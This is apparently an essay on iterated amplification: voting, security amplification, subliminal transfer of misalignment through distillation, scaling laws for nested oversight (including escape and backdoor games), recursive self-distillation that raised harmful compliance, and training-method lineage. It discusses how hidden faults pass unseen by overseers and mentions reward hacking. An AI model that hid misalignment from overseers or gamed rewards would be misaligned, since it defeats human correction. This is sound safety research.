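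All of this depends on the copies failing independently, but copies of one model have the same weights and so may fail on the same questions. Suppose that a tenth of the original failures are shared, so that 0.01% of questions get a harmful answer from every copy. Voting removes nearly all of the other failures but cannot remove these. The failure rate is then 0.05% after one round, 1.2% after three and 27% after five, so voting delays the problem by less than two rounds. Voting also makes errors more frequent on questions that the copies usually get wrong, as majority voting does on mathematics problems.

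Training on reward instead of imitation gives some protection against an overseer's mistakes without a vote. Christiano points out that if an overseer misjudges 1% of the time, she changes the average reward for an action by only 0.01. An agent that maximizes reward will still avoid anything she usually rates as terrible, whereas an imitator will copy her mistakes 1% of the time.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

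Christiano proposed *security amplification* to address failures that all copies of an agent share. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines reading an argument that persuades him to sabotage the group he is working with. If ten copies of him read the same argument, it would persuade all ten. He calls an input like this an attack, and wants to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

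His method divides questions into pieces so small that no copy of the agent reads a whole question. Suppose the agent misbehaves whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a group of copies, one sees only "not" and another sees only "solitaire". Others work with descriptions such as "the claim that person x isn't doing activity y". To show any copy the full phrase, an attacker has to get the group to write it, and the copies can make this harder by choosing their words partly at random.

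To make the idea more exact, Christiano defines the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q),$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person who makes up questions at random would come up with $Q$. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and $k_0$ the complexity of questions too simple to divide. If $k_0$ is less than $k_A$, the group can keep dividing a question until every piece is too simple to be an attack. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on one person, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

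People could check part of this. Christiano estimated that someone making up a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. If they concentrated on suspicious questions, he thought they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing at random. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. He was also sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one.

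The method makes the system worse at some tasks. For example, translations from French get worse if nobody in the group may read a whole sentence, and after enough rounds the system might only be able to tell its user to consult a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss as long as the group could still learn to use outside expertise.

Christiano also admitted that a group of corrigible agents, which are honest and help people correct mistakes, may not itself be corrigible. One member might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action is best according to those values. Each question is harmless alone, but together they make a system that maximizes its own guess about the user's values instead of deferring to her. This problem is close to Yudkowsky's objection about aligned parts. Christiano thought ordinary good sense wouldn't prevent it, and the people involved would need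 a better theory of which kinds of optimization are dangerous.

He later wrote that his procedure for dividing questions can't work on its own, but he still considered the general approach plausible. The closest thing to a test he described was a summer spent on a programming project that used the procedure, which left him more optimistic. A reader who later searched LessWrong found one passing mention of the idea in three years. The loop would need the properties that both kinds of amplification describe, but Christiano's essays on them report no measurements of either.

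### What a student inherits from its teacher

The calculations above assume perfect copying. Experiments on real distillation suggest that a model can copy more than its training data appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher's traits from data that have nothing to do with those traits. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

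1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any reply that contains anything else.
3. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The trait passed only between models that came from the same pretrained network. *Beyond Owls* (2026) cites a preference for owls that did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this by showing that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. They also found that misalignment can pass through numbers, code and written reasoning.

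Iterated amplification would normally meet the shared-base condition, since each version of X learns from answers that an earlier version helped to produce. A person could read every answer, correctly find nothing wrong, and still pass on a hidden fault. The same effect could also help if X is aligned, because its successor may inherit that disposition even for situations that the training questions never mention, as the oversight lemma requires. The person shares no base model with X, so her values presumably have to reach it through the content of her answers.

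Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that both misalignment and alignment can pass from teacher to student. They trained a teacher to give bad advice or misleading summaries in one narrow area, then used it to train students on harmless prompts. One of their methods was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only supplies the probability of each token. These students never trained on text the teacher wrote, yet they became more misaligned than students that imitated the teacher's text. Changing the prompts changed how much misalignment passed, while the teacher determined where it showed up most. An aligned teacher restored a misaligned student's alignment. Each experiment covers only one transfer from teacher to student, so the results don't show whether alignment or misalignment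 would prevail over many rounds.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by learning a small correction to the original weights instead of changing them. In one of their tests, training on numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that traits can pass without LoRA and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

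*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the original condition. With an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student, the share of answers naming tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, and cats and dogs also became rarer. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, only tigers moved by more than about two percentage points, again becoming rarer. The papers may disagree partly because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used base models, while the others mainly used models already trained as assistants. The disagreement matters for iterated amplification because changing the base model between rounds could block hidden transfer only if the condition holds.

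Even when a trait passes from teacher to student, the student may not copy it faithfully. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student can move further towards a different colour than towards the teacher's favourite. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with an owl-loving teacher can't show whether the student has learned to like owls or only to mention them. This difference matters for alignment because a model that often mentions honesty may not be honest.

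### Chains of overseers

Christiano's induction also needs each overseer to successfully supervise a somewhat stronger successor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from misbehaving, and fitted curves relating skill in each role to general ability, as measured by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

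They then calculated the probability that *nested oversight* succeeds. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities at each step.

More steps make each one easier but give the chain more chances to break. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, a point of general ability is worth a point of skill in both roles, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With $n$ equal steps, the chance of success is

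$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(800/n - 400)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

One step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, and four steps 33%, the best result. With 20 steps, the chance falls back to 9%. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, one step would be best, with a 1% chance of success, and dividing the gap into more steps would lower that chance.

The table gives the results for the real games, using the best number of steps for each.

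| Game | The Guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them | 13.5% | Increases |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Increases |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% | Two over a middle range, then one |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Increases |

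The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These figures don't estimate how often iterated amplification would fail. Engels and colleagues told the Houdini models to work against oversight, whereas Christiano hopes that each new agent will be aligned and that the overseer will only have to deal with occasional lapses. The models, which were from 2025 or earlier, also played only single steps. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one could make a mistake in the next more likely. It also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. But catching a killer in Mafia, for example, doesn't make the killer a good villager, so the experiment doesn't include the step that Christiano's oversight lemma is about.

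### Measuring alignment round by round

The most direct evidence comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They started with two open models of 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. In each round, the model acted as its own teacher:

1. The teacher answered one of the requests with a short cue added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".
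2. The student, which was the same model without the cue, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the answer.
3. The updated student became the next teacher.

The cues did not make the original models more willing to help with harmful requests, but over many rounds both models began to comply. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions not used in training, the cue "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. Compliance rose less, to between 47% and 73%, when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", lowered compliance or left it about the same.

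Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user who praised the model for refusing, and compliance still rose to up to 64%. The models did as well as before on mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who tested only their capabilities would have seen nothing wrong. The effect was more severe in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

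The headline figures come from the point in training where compliance was highest, so they show how far the models can drift, not where they usually end up. Compliance is also a narrow measure of alignment. A model that stops refusing has lost a restriction its developers gave it, but it hasn't necessarily acquired aims of its own.

A more important difference from iterated amplification is that these rounds contain distillation but hardly any amplification, since adding the word "Excellent" doesn't produce better answers. On Mennen's account, the amplification step is supposed to repair the damage from distillation, and nothing in this experiment could do that. We should expect some drift when models train on their own output without correction. *Break Step* (2026), which measured text quality rather than alignment, followed eight small models through generations of such training. Five drifted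 slowly, becoming between a third and about 100% worse at predicting text by the third generation, and the other three stopped writing coherently.

Voting also can't fix the drift towards compliance. All copies of the model have the same changed weights, so three of them would mostly agree to help with the same harmful request.

A careful overseer would probably have noticed the problem in the main experiment, because the model also began to comply with the requests it was training on. She would have had less warning when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the models only on harmless prompts. Randomly chosen prompts caused no misalignment. But when the researchers used an already misaligned model to search for harmless prompts that would make the student behave more like it, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Developers are unlikely to choose such prompts by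 accident. Still, an overseer could approve every question and answer in that training set and end up with a model that helps with most harmful requests, which she would discover only by testing it on other prompts.

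## Which line current language-model training descends from

Expert iteration has a documented descendant among language-model training methods. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a model on its own successful reasoning and name expert iteration as an inspiration. Iterated amplification has no descendant as clear. Several later developers cite it or use its name, but most would probably have built much the same thing without it.

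A method *depends* on an idea if its developers would otherwise have built something different, or built the same thing much later. A citation doesn't show this, because researchers cite work they built on, but also work that a reviewer expects to see or that they noticed was similar after they had finished. They may also pick up an idea from a colleague and never cite the essay it came from.

To separate these cases, it helps to check whether each method's developers cite ExIt or AlphaGo Zero, and whether they cite iterated amplification. It also helps to check whether the method uses anything that only the alignment version of the loop had, such as a person who judges answers with the model's help, or a step chosen because it keeps the model aligned.

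### Training on answers that pass a check

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with a large set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning on each question and gives an answer.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the program shows the model the right one as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
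3. The program keeps all reasoning that ends in the right answer, and removes the hints.
4. The original model trains on this collection, and the trained version answers the questions in the next round.

Without the hints, the model stops improving once it fails to solve any new questions, because it learns nothing from failures. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

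Zelikman and colleagues compare their answer check to the feedback from ExIt's expert, but note that their expert never changes and that they train no value network. They cite neither AlphaGo Zero nor iterated amplification. Their remark about inspiration is good evidence of influence, since they could have listed ExIt only as related work.

STaR checks only the final answer. For example, one question asks where a person can gain knowledge other than at school or from text. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where someone can do that, then answered "meeting" without explaining why. The reasoning passed because the answer was right. STaR doesn't have a person combining the steps, who might have rejected this reasoning.

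Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints, which in their early tests produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. Their model instead makes 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. The program keeps up to ten correct attempts per problem, retrains the original model on them, and repeats. They call the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating something hidden and fitting a model to the estimate. The estimation step gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ the weight

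$$q(y|x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y|x),$$

where $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the model's probability of writing the answer and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Wrong answers get no weight, and the correct ones keep their relative probabilities. The training step moves the model towards these weights.

The amplifier here consists of repeated attempts and a checker that selects the successful ones. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Training on the successful attempt then makes the model more likely to solve the problem in a single attempt. If the model never solves the problem, there is no successful attempt to train on.

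Singh and colleagues also tested whether repeating the loop is better than one large round. On the MATH problems, one round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3% accuracy, while two ordinary rounds gave 41.0% and three gave 41.9%, so repetition helped a little with a true score. On a smaller set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round and the second made the model worse, probably because it had overfitted to the training problems.

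"Beyond Human Data" cites ExIt, shows that ExIt fits its own two steps with tree search as the amplifier, and suggests adding search to its method later. But it derives the algorithm from work on expectation-maximization that goes back to 1997, and from an earlier method called Reinforced Self-Training. That derivation doesn't need ExIt, so the paper cites the game-playing work without clearly depending on it.

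ExIt could still have influenced them through STaR, which they also cite. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) lists four other works that adopted STaR's procedure. Researchers who learned the method indirectly can owe something to ExIt without having read it.

Zelikman and colleagues also suggested using STaR on questions without known answers by treating the majority answer as correct. Singh and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues carried out one round of this in 2022. Known answers are costly to collect, so machine-learning researchers had a practical reason to remove the outside score. A method that works without an external objective therefore did not necessarily come from alignment theory.

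### DeepSeek-R1 and the search it abandoned

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason with very little human demonstration. The first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them by comparing the final number with the known one or by running the code on test cases. The algorithm then scored each answer relative to the other answers in its group:

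$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the second reward for correct formatting, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

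R1-Zero's training is closer to REINFORCE, the algorithm that ExIt outperformed on Hex, than to ExIt. It has no separate expert, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. R1-Zero also learned to think for longer, rather than to turn slow thinking into fast thinking as ExIt does. Its answers grew longer throughout training because longer reasoning earned more reward.

Training for the full R1 model does include a step like STaR's. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled many answers, kept the best, and trained a model on them together with other material. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the total at about 800,000 examples. A second round of reinforcement learning followed. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models to imitate the large one.

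According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo, but gave it up after running into two problems. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, whereas a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, so the tree grows much faster. Limiting its growth could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to judge unfinished reasoning, which was so hard to train that the language model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

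The failed attempt shows that the team knew the AlphaGo line and wanted to follow it, but not that R1-Zero grew out of the attempt. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek says only that the attempt came early in the project, not whether it came before or after R1-Zero. The paper's diagram therefore shows tree search and R1-Zero as separate branches from the same starting problem.

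Iterated amplification has no role in DeepSeek's account, although DeepSeek faced the problem it was meant for. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning problems, but a program can't check whether a reply to an ordinary request is helpful. For such requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models had compared, and a second on 106,000 examples marked safe or unsafe. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. So where DeepSeek had no outside score, it limited the training and did not try to build a better judge.

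### Making a model behave as if it had read a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced a technique called context distillation. They worked at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had recently founded. They wrote a prompt of 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model that reads the prompt first behaves more like that assistant, but the prompt takes up space and computing time in every conversation. Context distillation trains the model to behave the same way without it. The loss is

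$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $p_0(X|C)$ is the probability the original model assigns to a text $X$ given the prompt $C$, and $p_\theta(X)$ is the probability the new model assigns to $X$ without the prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

This differs from training on the text of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, but one that was only trained on the list doesn't, because the list isn't in its context, although it will recognize the pattern if someone starts counting.

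Here the prompt is the amplification step and the training is the distillation step. The distilled model may have been slightly worse than the prompted one, which human raters preferred about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues ran one round, but thought it might be interesting to repeat the technique, and compared repeating it to giving a model a long-term memory or a "pseudo-identity". The 2026 experiments in which models gradually stopped refusing harmful requests repeated a similar step.

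Askell and colleagues cite iterated amplification alongside *debate*, in which AI systems argue before a judge, as a reason to study models that predict human preferences, since both proposals may depend on how well AI systems can evaluate one another. They don't connect it to context distillation, the part of their paper that most resembles it, so the citation doesn't show that one came from the other. They use context distillation to save space and computation, and their discussion of related work mentions neither ExIt nor AlphaGo Zero.

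### Critiques guided by written principles

Anthropic's next method is the strongest candidate for influence from Christiano's proposal. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Their procedure has two stages, with the first three steps below forming the first stage:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
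2. The model criticizes its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. It does this several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
3. A pretrained model trains on the final versions.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each of many requests, and another model chooses the better one according to a principle.
5. A preference model learns from these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

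In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The model then rewrites its answer to advise against it, and the next model learns to give the rewritten answer straight away.

The principles replaced human labels only for harm. The preference model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by an AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. Raters judged the final models less harmful than models trained with human labels for harm.

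The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content, and later rewrites changed little. Too much reinforcement learning made the model scold users or add stock reassurances to most of its replies, as one would expect from over-optimizing an imperfect measure. The procedure runs once, but Bai and colleagues expected they could repeat the second stage by collecting new AI feedback as the model changed.

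Bai and colleagues' first motive is to have AI systems help supervise other AI systems. They write that this can work if the supervisor's abilities grow along with those of the system it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned. Christiano's induction needs almost the same two conditions. Researchers who only wanted to win at Go would have had no reason to state the second. Bai and colleagues cite iterated amplification and debate as specific proposals for this kind of supervision. They cite AlphaZero only as an example of AI that is better than people at some tasks, and they don't cite ExIt.

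The procedure also makes sense without the alignment argument. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that explains its refusals instead of evading questions, rules that people can read, and a way to change the model's goals without collecting new labels. A company with no interest in alignment theory could want all of these, and also want to spend less on human raters. The method doesn't split questions into easier ones or have a person judge individual cases with the model's help. Bai and colleagues also don't argue that alignment would last through repeated rounds. They describe their work as an extension of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and say their first stage is very similar to earlier methods in which models criticize their own answers.

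### An instance of iterated amplification, found separately

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which describes recursive reward modeling, comes closest to claiming descent. Leike, Krueger and colleagues wrote it at DeepMind within weeks of the main paper on iterated amplification. A user gives feedback on an agent's behavior, a reward model learns from the feedback, and the agent trains on the model's rewards. The first agent, $A_1$, learns this way from the user alone. $A_1$ then helps her judge the second agent, $A_2$, which later helps her judge $A_3$, and so on.

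One of their examples is an agent that learns to write fantasy novels. The user can't read and assess every draft, so other agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. $A_{k-1}$ learns to help evaluate the work of $A_k$, which is a different task from doing the work. In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification, by contrast, X answered both the original questions and the subquestions.

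The scheme assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. It also requires the user to divide the evaluation without leaving out anything important. If none of the helpers checks whether the plot is consistent, the next agent isn't rewarded for keeping it consistent. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next. If mistakes don't grow this way, and each use of reward modeling yields an aligned agent, then all the agents are aligned by induction. Christiano had argued for ALBA in the same way.

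Leike and colleagues write that their method "can be thought of as an instance of iterated amplification" that uses reward modeling in place of imitation. The paper makes the method look like a direct descendant of amplification, but a co-author later explained that they had understood amplification to be something quite different while developing the idea. Christiano also believed they had arrived at it mostly independently. This is surprising, because his ALBA essay had already combined amplification with a learned reward. Apparently even alignment researchers could find the loop without getting it from him and recognize the resemblance afterwards.

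In the same exchange, Christiano thought it quite likely that training methods would take this form even if nobody ever read his work, and pointed to ExIt and AlphaGo Zero. He had introduced the concept mostly as a tool for analysis, and by that standard its success doesn't depend on whether anyone built a system because of it.

### A borrowed name, and systems without reference lists

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, released its first models in April 2025 and said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's method. The company describes the two steps in general terms that would fit ExIt equally well.

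The description gives no role to a person who combines the model's answers. The method could still count as iterated amplification, since Christiano has said that the human isn't essential to his framework and that the process might start from some simple core of trustworthy reasoning instead. But to differ from ExIt in more than name, it would need an amplification step chosen because it preserves alignment as well as because it improves the answers. The method's name is good evidence that someone at the company knew of the idea, but weak evidence of where the algorithm came from.

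It is harder to tell which line the leading commercial models of 2026 descend from, because their developers publish long documents on the models' abilities and risks but seldom a full training recipe with references. A statement that a model learns from its own best answers, or that models help to train their successors, fits both lines. Christiano has remarked that all the main laboratories treat task decomposition as a core part of alignment, which suggests that they use his idea or one very like it. But he was describing their approach to alignment research, not how they train the models they sell.

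### The lineage

| Method | Cites ExIt or AlphaGo Zero? | Cites iterated amplification? | Uses anything only the alignment line had? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | ExIt, as an inspiration | No | No |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | ExIt, as a related method | No | No |
| Context distillation (Askell and colleagues) | Not in its related work | Yes, but about preference models | No |
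| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | AlphaZero only, as an example of superhuman AI | Yes, as an earlier proposal | In its aims, but not clearly in its procedure |
| Recursive reward modeling (Leike and colleagues) | Uses AlphaGo as an example of creative play | Yes, and calls itself an instance of it | Yes, a person who judges with AI help |
| DeepSeek-R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | AlphaGo, as the inspiration for an abandoned attempt | Has no role in its account | No |
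| Deep Cogito's models | No reference list | Uses its name | None described |

Iterated amplification has no visible influence on the methods that learn from checkable answers. These methods don't necessarily all descend from ExIt either, because only STaR credits it as a source, and R1-Zero belongs mainly to ordinary reinforcement learning. Papers on supervising AI do cite iterated amplification, but their authors would be expected to know it.

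OpenAI's book-summarization project, whose authors included Christiano and Leike, is the best example of a working system with the ingredient in the last column, because people used the model's shorter summaries to judge its longer ones.

### What reference lists can miss

Some of the people who worked on iterated amplification later worked on the methods in the table. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2018 paper with Christiano at OpenAI and is an author of both Anthropic papers. Bai and colleagues thank Christiano for discussions and name Amodei among the colleagues whose conversations shaped their ideas. William Saunders, who helped write the 2019 project proposals on iterated amplification, was the first author of a 2022 OpenAI paper on models that criticize their own answers. Bai and colleagues call that paper, among others, very similar to their first stage.

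These links show that Christiano's ideas could easily have reached Anthropic in conversation, but the same kind of evidence supports the other line. Andy Jones, another author of both Anthropic papers, had published a study in 2021 of how AlphaZero-style programs improve at Hex with more computation, so he must have known the game-playing loop very well. According to the statement of contributions in *Constitutional AI*, Jared Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues, and none of the four had worked on the 2018 amplification paper. The statement gives no source for the ideas.

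The way these papers describe their problem is better evidence of influence. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and four others included among the practical problems of AI safety *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising an AI when checking everything it does would take too much time or money. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are proposed answers, and Constitutional AI's "scaling supervision" is a similar one. A shared problem can influence which experiments people try, even if they take no details from earlier proposals. That probably happened at Anthropic, since a team that only wanted cheaper labels would have been unlikely to worry about whether the supervisor stays aligned.

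Alignment researchers also influenced current training through a method for learning a reward from people's choices between pairs of examples, which Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three co-authors published in 2017. Constitutional AI extends this method, and DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness also learns from comparisons, although an AI makes them. The case for dependence is much stronger here than for anything in the table, because Constitutional AI's second stage copies the 2017 procedure and changes only who makes the comparisons. But learning a reward from comparisons doesn't require the amplify-and-distill loop, so someone could credit Christiano with a large influence on how companies train language models and still doubt that iterated amplification contributed much.

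### What would settle the question

Dated internal documents would be the best evidence. For example, a memo written before the first Constitutional AI experiments that proposed self-critique as a simplified version of amplification would show dependence, even if the published paper had never cited Christiano. A memo that discussed only the cost of human labels would count against dependence.

The developers' own accounts would also help, especially Kaplan's. The developers would need to say what they would have built without amplification, since many people knew about it but weren't influenced by it. Accounts from the time would be more useful than later ones, because people tend to remember a neater path to a discovery than the one they took. The researchers who proposed recursive reward modeling gave their account in the discussion that followed their paper, and it contradicted what a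 reader would have guessed from the citation.

The remaining possibility is a design choice that only the alignment argument would justify. DeepSeek's decision to reward its model for reasoning in a single language, even though this slightly lowered performance, does not meet that test. DeepSeek did so because people find such reasoning easier to read, which a company could want for its customers' sake.

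A more convincing case would be a developer that trained each new model only on answers whose every step an assisted overseer could follow, and kept this rule after tests showed that a model trained without it scored higher. A developer that wanted only the higher score would drop the rule. If the developer kept it because each model has to be a trustworthy overseer for the next, the choice would be hard to explain without Christiano's argument or one very much like it.
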